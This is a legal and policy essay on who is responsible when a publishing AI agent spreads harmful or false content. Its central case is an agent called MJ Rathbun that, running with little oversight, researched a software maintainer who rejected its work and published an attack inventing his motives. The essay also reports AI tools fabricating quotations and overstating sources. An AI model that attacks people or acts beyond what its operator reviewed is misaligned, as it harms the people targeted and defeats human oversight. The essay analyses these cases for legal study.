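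The operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh quotes in a post reprinted by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog about it frequently. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack and did not review it before it was published. (The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the denials around it suggest that a "not" is missing.) The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only "you should act more professional", and kept it running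 for six days after the attack.

At the start of each session, the agent read a personality file called SOUL.md. In it, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" and instructed to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" if it was right. The file included a rule against being an asshole or leaking private information, along with the line "Everything else is fair game." The agent was also invited to edit the file, and the operator does not know when some of the most combative lines appeared. Shambaugh points out that nothing in the file resembles a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt used to defeat a model's safety training.

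Shambaugh, the victim of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He has no logs beyond the agent's public activity. If the operator ordered or wrote the attack, a court could judge the operator like any other author. A "should have known" standard matters most in the most likely case, where the operator learned of the post only after it was online.

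### What each party could have known

| Party | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent had a public blog, a combative personality file and instructions not to ask before replying | The agent had reported the angry reaction, and the post was there to read |
| Each developer | Whatever passed through its own model, and general evidence of how that model behaves | News coverage, which did not show whose model had written the post |
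| Agent | The stated reason for closing the proposal and Shambaugh's public record, but nothing about his private motives | Criticism from other people on the project |

The operator could not have predicted an attack on this particular man. But an agent told to blog about its work, answer critics without asking permission and never back down was quite likely to publish something hostile about someone who rejected its work.

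The developers were less well placed to know. One company's server presumably processed the request that produced the post, but that server handles a vast number of requests, and the company may have seen nothing of the dispute that led to the post. Each developer surely knew that its model could write personal attacks. YouTube similarly knew that most of its streams contained copyrighted material, but that awareness was too general to count as knowledge of any one video.

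The agent failed by claiming to know why a stranger had made a decision when its only evidence was the decision itself. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but no court is known to have ruled on it. Much of it was speculation about his motives, and American law usually protects opinions that do not imply false facts, so the invented details would be a better basis for a defamation claim.

### Imputing and pooling knowledge

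Under a rule called imputation, agency law normally treats a principal (the person an agent acts for) as knowing anything relevant to the agent's work that the agent knows or has reason to know. If an estate agent has seen the sawdust around a house she is selling, the law treats the owner as having seen it too. Under the same rule, the operator of the town account would be treated as knowing both mayors' names, and Rathbun's operator would be treated as knowing that the agent had found nothing about Shambaugh's motives.

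For software, imputation works only by analogy. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents at common law, and under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a computer program cannot be one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that software does not become a legal agent by acting like one. Kolt mentions a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. He also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that agency stops being useful where a system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

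Chesterman's objection has more force if the aim is to explain an agent's behaviour than if it is to stop operators from benefiting by not looking. An operator who answers "dont ask me" has chosen to let the agent do the reading, so it seems fair to treat the operator as knowing what the agent read. Agency law makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal and solely for other purposes, such as an employee who is stealing from the firm. Rathbun's operator might try to rely on this exception if the agent had rewritten its own personality file. The argument would probably fail, because the operator had allowed the rewriting and the agent was still doing its assigned job, even if it did it badly.

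Pooling goes further by adding together what different people in an organisation know. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the leading American case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the legally required reports. The appeal court approved an instruction that let the jury add up what individual employees knew about the withdrawals and the reporting rules. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowledge by dividing its work finely enough. Later courts have been much less willing to combine pieces of knowledge that employees held innocently into an intent to deceive.

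Pooling suits an operator who runs several agents. If one agent files the treasurer's complaint and another reposts the accusation, the operator should count as knowing about the complaint, unless a genuine barrier like those banks use kept the two agents apart. But pooling would not have helped Shambaugh against the developers, because no established rule combines the knowledge of separate companies. Although the work was divided between providers, the operator was the one party who could have seen everything, because the agent ran on a machine the operator controlled.

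### Bringing knowledge home to a person

When a public figure has to prove actual malice under American defamation law, the people responsible for the publication must themselves have had that state of mind. It is not enough that someone else at the company knew the truth. Adams applied this rule in *Starbuck*, where a filmmaker is suing over false statements by Google's AI. At a newspaper, the responsible people are usually the reporter and the editors, but Adams found little case law on who they are when software composes the statement. Because building and managing such a system is a team effort, she would not rule out that they included Google's legal department, which had received Starbuck's letters.

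Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted this for now as an allegation supporting malice, because it was at least possible that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately. The admission would be poor evidence at trial, because a language model can generate a confession to almost anything if the conversation leads that way, and it cannot observe its developers' motives. Rathbun's comments about its operator would also be poor evidence. In one, Rathbun wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

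The bring-home rule is easy to apply to a single operator, but it rewards organisations for leaving nobody in charge. If a company lets an agent publish and tells its staff never to read the output, there may be no responsible person whose state of mind a court can examine. A specification could prevent this by requiring every operator to name a person who is responsible for the account and receives complaints about it.

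### The programmer's state of mind

In a Singapore case about cryptocurrency, the court considered what the person who wrote the software knew. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on an exchange run by a company called Quoine. The programmer, Mr Boonen, had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if the exchange's list of orders became empty or abnormally thin. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update some of its systems, the exchange forced some customers to buy ether at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had knowingly exploited it.

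Nobody at either company knew about the trades as they happened, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) examined what the programmer knew. It asked whether he had written the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. The majority found that he had not. Knowledge of that type of mistake could have been enough, since programmers "are not expected to be prophets" and he did not have to foresee the exact error.

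According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The appeal court included any knowledge he gained up to the time of each contract, so that the test would also cover someone who discovers the problem later and leaves the program running to profit from it.

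Both points are useful for publishing agents. An operator need not have foreseen an attack on Shambaugh if an attack on somebody was foreseeable. What the operator learned during the six days after the attack should also count for anything the agent published or left online in that time. But the court tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model's output can vary from run to run and depends on text its operator has never seen. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved. Looking only at the programmer's state of mind would often lead to the conclusion that nobody had the relevant knowledge.

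### Statutes that name a responsible party

Section 226(15) of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* addresses responsibility more directly, by treating a person who makes an automated tool available on a service as controlling the content it generates. For Rathbun's blog, that would point to the operator. However, the rule only helps identify who provides certain websites, and the Act's main duties for sites of that kind concern pornography. It also attributes control of the content to that person without attributing knowledge of it. Even so, it is a better model than the Act's clause about bots, which depends on an assumed controller's state of mind.

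California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If California law applied to Rathbun's operator, they could not defend themselves by saying that the agent acted by itself, but they might be able to by showing that they could not have foreseen the harm. The law therefore makes the "should have known" standard more important, because much of the argument would be about foreseeability.

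Delaware is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would run. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an entity that could own property, sue and be sued. Its single member would have to keep it adequately funded, and the company would have to log its activities. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after underfunding it or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The state's test would last 30 months, and a committee would choose which companies to admit. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that legislators will not consider the plan until 2027.

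The plan would give someone in Shambaugh's position a named defendant with some money and a record of what the agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents does not yet exist, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar entity, the A-corp, partly to solve that problem. But the plan would also protect operators who are merely careless. Telling an agent "dont ask me" is neither fraud nor a wilful violation, so a claimant might recover only what the company held. Owners of ordinary limited companies remain liable for their own negligence, and Delaware should make clear that the same applies here. It should also specify whose knowledge counts as the company's, because a company with no human managers has nobody whose knowledge can be attributed to it.

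The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan's authors have a stake in it. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee, and Nay's firm, Norm Ai, leads the project. The lawyer who drafted the bill told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part.

### Testing the scholarly proposals on Rathbun

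Besides judging conduct by reasonableness, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. They add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Suppose Rathbun's operator had hired a stranger, described him as a god, given him a blog and told him to answer critics without asking first. If the stranger then attacked someone in a post, most people would call the operator careless, and the case against the operator is just as strong when the agent is software. The case against a developer would depend on whether a reasonably designed model would write a post like Rathbun's when given such an ordinary personality file. Shambaugh would need the operator's logs to find out which model wrote the post before bringing that case.

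Mukherjee and Chang propose examining the system for evidence about the people who made and used it, an approach they call operational agency. They treat the system's goals as evidence of those people's intent, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety features as evidence of their care. They argue that if a system's logs show that it predicted a harm, its developer cannot claim the harm was unforeseeable, just as a drug company cannot disown a side effect that appeared in its trials. Rathbun's personality file would be good evidence about goals. If Rathbun's logs also contained a line such as "this will damage his reputation", they would be good evidence that the harm was foreseeable, though mainly against the operator, who could read them.

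This approach could discourage developers from building systems that record risks. A cautious model might list twenty possible harms before every post, and whichever harm occurred, a claimant would find it on the list. Mukherjee and Chang have a partial answer in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that weather broadcasts had forecast. The court found the tugs' owners liable although most of the industry did not supply radios either. A developer who removed risk warnings to avoid creating evidence could likewise be at fault. Courts would still need to distinguish specific warnings from routine ones.

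Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a formula for what a company knows. Each method of finding out a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

The company's score for a fact is the score of the best method available to it. The company has constructive knowledge of the fact if that score reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes. It has actual knowledge only if it ran the method, and it is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoided a method that was easy and reliable.

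Suppose a search for the treasurer's name takes 5 seconds and misses the report of the dropped charge 5% of the time, and the agent misreads the report 5% of the time when the search finds it. The combined error rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10%. With a reference time of 60 seconds, the score is 0.83, so the town account would have constructive knowledge under any threshold up to that level. A perfectly reliable call to the prosecutor's office that takes a day to get an answer would score less than 0.001, but it would score 0.5 if the reference time were also a day. So the result depends heavily on numbers that a court or regulator would have to choose. The formula also gives 0.5 to an instant answer that is wrong half the time, even though such an answer is too unreliable to justify publishing an accusation. Perrier tested the formula only in a toy simulation of two imaginary firms,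 with 62 documents and four facts to find.

Perrier's formula is still useful in the Rathbun case, where it makes the operator's ignorance harder to excuse than the agent's. No search could have established Shambaugh's private motives, so the agent could not have discovered that its claims about them were false. It could only have noticed that it had no support for them. The operator could have found out what the agent had published by opening its blog, which takes seconds and is almost certain to work. But the formula doesn't explain when someone has a reason to ask a question. It measures how easily a company could have answered one, and an operator can easily answer millions.

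Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been only a report on someone's inner state. Courts infer it from conduct and impute it to companies, so they could do the same with AI systems. The law firm Jones Walker quotes their article: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Rathbun researched one man, put his name in the title of a post and published it within hours of his decision, which would look like a deliberate attack if a person had done it. But if a court imputed that intent to an operator who had never seen the post, it would treat carelessness as malice, and a finding of malice in defamation law can lead to punitive damages. Attributed intent is more useful for showing that the post was no accident than for measuring the operator's fault.

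Gervais and Nay also conclude that attribution serves the practical purposes of legal personhood while preserving human responsibility. Two months later, Nay proposed a new legal entity whose human member would usually not be liable for its debts. The two positions can coexist, since a company is not a person in the moral sense, but the Delaware plan would preserve less human responsibility than the article's approach would.

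The most workable rule for a specification combines imputation with the Singapore court's timing. An operator should be treated as having any information in the agent's context window or in memory files the agent could open, along with every complaint that reached the operator. The relevant period should run from the day the agent starts until the item comes down. A developer should answer for tendencies revealed by its own testing or users' reports, such as inventing motives, but not for the facts behind a particular post.

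### A careful person, an editor or the best model

After deciding whose knowledge counts, a court would still have to decide how much the agent should have inferred from it. For example, a reader would have to notice the old mayor's name to suspect that the post is old. The court could compare the agent with an ordinary careful person, a professional editor, or the best model available.

Tort law starts from the standard of a reasonable person and raises it for people with above-average ability, but generally doesn't lower it for adults with below-average ability. Under section 289 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people must show the attention, perception, memory, knowledge and judgement of a reasonable person, plus any superior ability they actually have. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third), which Mukherjee and Chang apply to AI developers, also takes above-average skill and knowledge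 into account. A racing driver who sees a skid coming therefore has to use what he knows, while a learner has to drive as safely as everyone else.

An agent should be held at least to the standard of a careful person. An operator who saves money by using a small model that cannot compare two names is still responsible if a careful person would have compared them. The agent's advantages then raise the standard. A person skimming posts might miss a mayor's name in the fourth paragraph, but an agent processes every word and has the current mayor's name in its instructions. Rathbun's research skill also raises the standard, because an agent that could search a man's past code contributions could also have looked up his project's policy on AI.

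The professional editor is a less suitable minimum. The previous section compared the town account's job to that of a letters page editor, but the editor of a village newsletter does the same job without a journalist's training. Professional standards should apply when an account presents itself as professional, as Bloomberg does, or when its operator is a news organisation. Professionals can also be careless. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article by its senior AI reporter, who had used AI and attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site retracted the article and the reporter apologised. The professional standard should therefore be what a professional ought to do, which in this case was to check the quotations with Shambaugh.

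Using the best available model as the standard would be unfair to most operators. Developers release better models every few months, so an agent that was careful in March could be negligent by June without having changed. The best model may also be expensive or unavailable to the public. Comparison with other models can still provide useful evidence. If several cheap models would all have noticed the old mayor, an operator will struggle to explain why theirs did not, much as the tugs' owners struggled to explain why they had no radios.

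### Facts buried in training data

During training, a model may have processed a local newspaper's report of the dropped charge, along with billions of other pages. Mukherjee and Chang call such material "embedded knowledge" and argue that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a risk that the training data described. They accept that courts would have to work out the limits.

Their argument is convincing for general knowledge. Any capable model can explain that prosecutors sometimes drop charges, that old posts circulate without dates, and that false accusations can ruin people. An agent should apply these facts without being prompted, and a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have known them.

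It is much weaker for a single fact about a single person. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers rather than storing each page, so a report that the model processed once may have left no usable trace. People are not held to everything they have ever read, either. A subscriber who saw the report six years ago would count as knowing it today only if a reasonable person would have remembered it.

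Perrier's emphasis on reliability suggests that a fact from training should count as available if the model produces it consistently when given the task as it arose, without hints. An assessor could test this by giving the same model the undated post twenty times and asking about the case. The assessor must not ask "Was the charge dropped?", since that question gives away the answer. If the model mentions the dropped charge nineteen times, the agent had reason to know. If it does so only once, the fact was not available, and the other nineteen answers might include an invented conviction. Because models invent such things, an agent that seems to recall a fact about a named person should treat the recollection as a reason to search and never as a source.

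### Whether the bar would rise without limit

If superior ability counts against whoever has it, every improvement in AI will increase what agents should have known. This is explicit in Perrier's formula, where a cheaper or more accurate method can only raise a company's score. Operators might then prefer weaker models, and an agent could eventually be at fault for any falsehood it repeated, which would amount to strict liability.

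Part of this is true and acceptable. When a check that once took a day takes a second, people are entitled to expect it more often, as they came to expect ships to carry radios. Operators do have an incentive to choose a weaker model, but it is limited because they must always meet the standard of a careful person. Doctors have a similar incentive not to specialize, since courts expect more of a heart surgeon than of a family doctor, but people still become heart surgeons because patients want them.

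The rule about superior ability concerns how well someone uses the information they have, and does not by itself create a duty to look for more. A skin specialist sitting opposite a stranger on a train does not have to examine him. Similarly, an agent that could investigate every name in every post has to investigate a particular name only if there is a reason to, such as an old date or an accusation of theft. Some facts are also impossible to discover, however capable the agent is. If the prosecutor had dropped the charge without telling anyone, no model could have found out.

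Finally, the standard should be fixed at the time of publication. A model released in 2028 may immediately notice a sign that an agent missed in 2026, and anyone using the newer model to review the case will be tempted to call the sign obvious. A fair reviewer would judge the agent by what it, or a careful person with the same text and tools, could have noticed at the time of the repost.

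## What an agent should infer about where material came from

A reviewer can fault an agent for missing a clue only if a careful reader would have drawn a conclusion from it. Many useful clues concern provenance, meaning where an item came from, who made it, when, and how it changed on the way. No known court decision lists the conclusions an agent should draw from such clues. The table lists proposed conclusions, based on newsroom practice and on cases like Vinci's, and gives the limits of each, because people read too much into clues as often as they miss them.

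| Clue | What it supports | What it does not support | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date, or an old one | The facts may have changed since | That they have changed, or how | Search for later developments, and give the original date in any post |
| A copy presented as an original | An earlier version exists and may contain more | That the content is false | Find the earliest version and credit it |
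| Many reports that trace to one source | That the source made the claim | That anybody else confirmed it | Count them as one report and name the source |
| An account that imitates another | The imitated person or organisation probably did not post the item | That the claim is false | Check the real organisation's website or account |
| A quotation absent from the cited page | The page is not a source for those words | That the person never said them | Remove the quotation unless another source has it |
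| An image older than the event | The image does not show the event | That the event did not happen | Drop the image and judge the report without it |

In the treasurer's case, for example, the old mayor's name would not justify a post announcing that he is innocent.

### Old and missing dates

An item can have several dates, including the day someone wrote it, the day a website last changed it and the day an agent fetched it. In 2008, readers of a story about United Airlines mistook the date at the top of the web page for the article's date.

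Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested whether language models make a similar mistake. They gave each model two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked what was true on a particular day. In one pair, the older version listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. Each version had a revision date, which was relevant to the question, and an irrelevant collection date, the day somebody downloaded it. The researchers swapped the collection dates, so that the older version now had the collection date that matched the day in the question. Accuracy fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped. Two leading commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1,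 lost at most 2.3 points on a set of 128 pages.

Judging whether old information still holds is harder. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which medical guidance, law, software documentation or platform rules had been reversed, and gave models genuine documents from before the reversal. GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong after reading a single outdated document, though it had answered all 83 correctly without one. An agent that remembered from its training that prosecutors had dropped the charge against the treasurer might similarly abandon that memory after reading the post.

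Ahmed and colleagues also gave four open models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the reversal and one after. The models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, the largest model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Operators can therefore expect a memory note reading "prosecutors dropped this charge in November 2020, so earlier reports are out of date" to work much better than two saved articles with different dates.

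### Copies and single sources

News organisations often copy one another, mostly with permission. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article at another outlet. In a sample they labelled by hand with an AI assistant's help, most of the matches came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication. A copy is therefore not suspicious in itself.

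However, a copy often lacks the details an agent most needs. To imitate the way local papers edit agency stories, Metales and colleagues removed the dateline, the agency's name and the first line, and cut the last 30% of the text. The edited article no longer shows when or where it began, and it may have lost the accused person's denial if that came near the end. An agent that finds a copy should look for the original before relying on the copy.

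Copies also make a claim look better supported than it is. In another experiment, the same researchers showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table gives the share each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
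| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models knew nothing else about these people, and they accepted true claims about as often as false ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note consistently, but it overcorrected. Three copies of one report provide only as much evidence as a single copy. The model had accepted the single report 64% of the time, but with the note it rejected every claim, including the true ones. An agent that did this would refuse to repeat most news from news agencies.

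Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most models chose facts from government agencies and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users. When the researchers printed a social media user's version twice, all the models chose it over the government's. But when the researchers printed it once and attributed it to two users, the models still chose the government's version. The repeated text apparently affected their answers more than the number of people behind it did.

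This suggests showing the agent only one copy of each report. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues found that doing so cut the share of copied lies that models accepted by 10 to 24 points, and lowered the share of truths they accepted by at most about 4 points. Ordinary software that compares wording can filter out nearly identical copies. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

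To catch reworded copies, the researchers compared names, dates, figures and quotations instead of wording:

novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

In the test, a novelty score below 0.4 counts as a sign of copying. Suppose a second article about the brickworks closing contains ten of the items the test compares, and eight of them were in the first article. Its novelty is 0.2, so the agent should not count it as confirmation. The test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the pairs in which two journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. To detect those pairs, an agent has to look for phrases such as "according to a press release" and trace them to the source.

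### Names that sound reliable

Schuster and colleagues invented the newspapers in their experiment by combining fictional towns with common endings such as "Herald", and the models still preferred these newspapers to individuals. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An impostor could therefore gain some credibility with an agent just by choosing the right kind of name, as Walter Bloomberg may have done with people in the tariff episode. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process images associate particular news brands with credibility, and that someone could exploit this to launder false content.

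Famous names do not always make a claim more believable, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a claim less often when Metales and colleagues attributed three identical copies to Reuters, AP and the BBC than when the outlets were unknown. The researchers suggest that identical text from three rivals may itself look suspicious. An agent should check the organisation's own website to see whether it links to the account or carries the same story, rather than rely on the account's name. That check would have exposed the false Vinci press release.

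Models also find it easier to recognise a poor source than to act on that judgement. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested models on documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say so if they could not answer. When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still repeated its contents 37 to 71% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so at least 99% of the time. The models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. OpenAI's o4-mini was then wrong at most 7% of the time.

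In one of the summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but still included a grant programme that appeared only there. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the result matters for cases like the treasurer's, where an agent has one post of unknown origin and nothing to contradict it.

### Quotations and citations

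Ars Technica's report on the attack on Shambaugh, published on 13 February 2026, attributed invented quotations to his blog. In a comment quoted by Techdirt, he replied that they "were not written by me, never existed". Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) said that publishing them had broken the site's policy. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) identifies the AI tools involved as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code. Ars Technica withdrew the article after two days and later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

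A simple program could have prevented this. It would search the cited page for the words inside each pair of quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If the words aren't there, the quotation should come out. If the agent could not open the page, any quotation it produces comes from the model rather than the page.

If an agent can't find a quotation on a page, the quotation may still be real, because the person may have said the words elsewhere or someone may have edited the page since. People can also conclude too much from a retraction. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the article's text and explain exactly what was wrong with it, because some readers had taken the retraction to mean that the wider story was untrue. An agent that finds a retracted article should stop citing it and check whether other sources support the same facts.

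Citations for ordinary claims fail more often, and in ways that are harder to notice. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked the links in their answers. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77% of the time. More searching made this worse. GPT-5.4's citations were accurate 79% of the time when it could make two tool calls and 17% when it could make 150. The method probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain cases as failures.

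*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) estimates that models and research agents invent 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cite. Other citations lead to a real page that contradicts the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI-written investment report that said Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. A reader who saw the official link would have had little reason to doubt the report's date.

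### What the agent added itself

A false date like this one comes from the model, even though it has a citation beside it. Before publishing, an agent should therefore separate what it read from what it added. Suppose it summarises the post about the treasurer as "Police have charged the club's treasurer, who faces up to five years in prison". The post contains the charge but not the prison term, so the model added the prison term. The agent should match each factual statement to a passage it has fetched. If it can't match a statement, it should search for a source or delete the statement.

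The model's confidence is a poor guide to which additions are true, because when it lacks a fact it may guess and word the guess as firmly as anything else. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, another answers 55 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and both decline the rest. The first gives more correct answers but makes almost five times as many errors, so someone choosing a model for a publishing agent might reasonably prefer the second.

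An agent can also add certainty that its sources lack. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of reports by seven AI systems, collecting the evidence for and against each conclusion from the pages the report cited. A model then scored how far each conclusion went beyond the evidence. For every system on every question set, at least 22% of conclusions were materially too strong. On the largest set, the figure was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

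One of the systems, GPT Luna 5.6, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. It overstated its conclusions less than most of the others, so failing to read sources can't be the main cause of overstatement, though Singha Roy and colleagues think it contributes. Citing unopened pages is still a serious fault in a publisher. An agent should cite only pages it has opened and report any disagreement between its sources.

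### Pictures, signatures and watermarks

After the attack on Shambaugh, a reader of The Shamblog ran a reverse image search on MJ Rathbun's profile photo. It led to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who died in 1943, so the photo did not show whoever was running the account. The reader also suggested that a human might be posing as a bot, but that did not follow from the photo. Another reader pointed out that agents built on OpenClaw tend to have names that refer to crabs or lobsters, and Rathbun had studied crustaceans.

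If a search finds a picture of a flooded street in a post from 2019, the picture cannot show this week's flood. But finding no earlier copy doesn't prove the picture is new, because the search may have missed one. An agent can rarely date a photo by looking at it, so it needs a search tool or a reliable record of the photo's history.

Content credentials are meant to provide such a record. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. C2PA describes the process roughly as follows:

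1. A camera or editing program records facts about a file, such as when it created the file, what edits it made and whether it used AI.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the signer holds.
4. Someone who receives the file uses software to recompute the hash, check the signature against the signer's public key, and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

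If the signature on a file's content credential is valid, the file has not changed since it was signed, and the recipient knows which product or organisation signed it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that trust depends on who the signer is. The signature doesn't show that the content is true. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene, and a genuine photo of a 2019 fire at a brickworks will still have a valid signature when somebody posts it as this morning's news. An agent can detect the wrong date in the second case by reading the date in the credential.

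A missing credential proves very little. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without one is "Maybe". Credentials are optional, and anyone can remove them. Even cropping a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard can leave the record out of date. A missing credential matters only when the supposed source normally signs everything it publishes, and even then a platform may have removed it.

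Watermarks are harder to remove because they are part of the content. Google's SynthID changes images in ways that people can't see but a detector can pick up. In text, it slightly alters how the model chooses among likely next words, which leaves a statistical pattern. The pattern is weak in short passages and fades if someone rewrites or translates the text. Detecting a SynthID watermark is good evidence that AI made or edited the item, though not that the item is false. Failing to detect one doesn't show that a person made the item, because many AI systems don't use SynthID. C2PA also allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of a credential, so software can recover the credential after someone removes it from the file.

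An agent that treats unlabelled images as photographs will often be wrong. Google said in May 2025 that it had watermarked more than 10 billion items, but labels often don't reach the people who see the content. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labelled about 30% of its 516 AI-generated test posts.

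### The European Union's labelling rules

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, should make labels more common. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of these duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply and newer ones had to from the start, as ComplianceHub.Wiki explains, so both are now covered. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but nobody has to label content published before the duties began, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Old unmarked material will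 therefore keep circulating.

Article 50(4) requires those who use the systems to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Usercentrics describes the exemption as covering content that a person reviews before publication. The operator of a publishing agent will therefore rarely qualify for it.

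If the town account were in the EU, its operator would probably have to label the agent's own summaries of local news. Unchanged reposts would not need a label, because the agent did not generate them. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which might cover someone who runs the account as a hobby. But an "AI-generated" label would do little to help the treasurer, since correctly labelled text could still be six years out of date.

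### What an agent can fairly be expected to notice

The table sorts these inferences by how well current agents make them. Some of the evidence comes from older or smaller models, so the sorting is provisional.

| How often agents succeed | Inference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably | Use the relevant date when the item states it | Leading models lost at most 2.3 points in the test by Oh and colleagues |
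| Reliably | Stop relying on information that a note marks as out of date | The largest model tested by Ahmed and colleagues did so in 50 of 50 cases |
| Reliably | Prefer a plainly better source when two conflict | o4-mini was wrong at most 7% of the time in the test by Ahdritz and Kleiman |
| Sometimes | Discount copies after learning that they share a source | One of four models did so consistently for Metales and colleagues |
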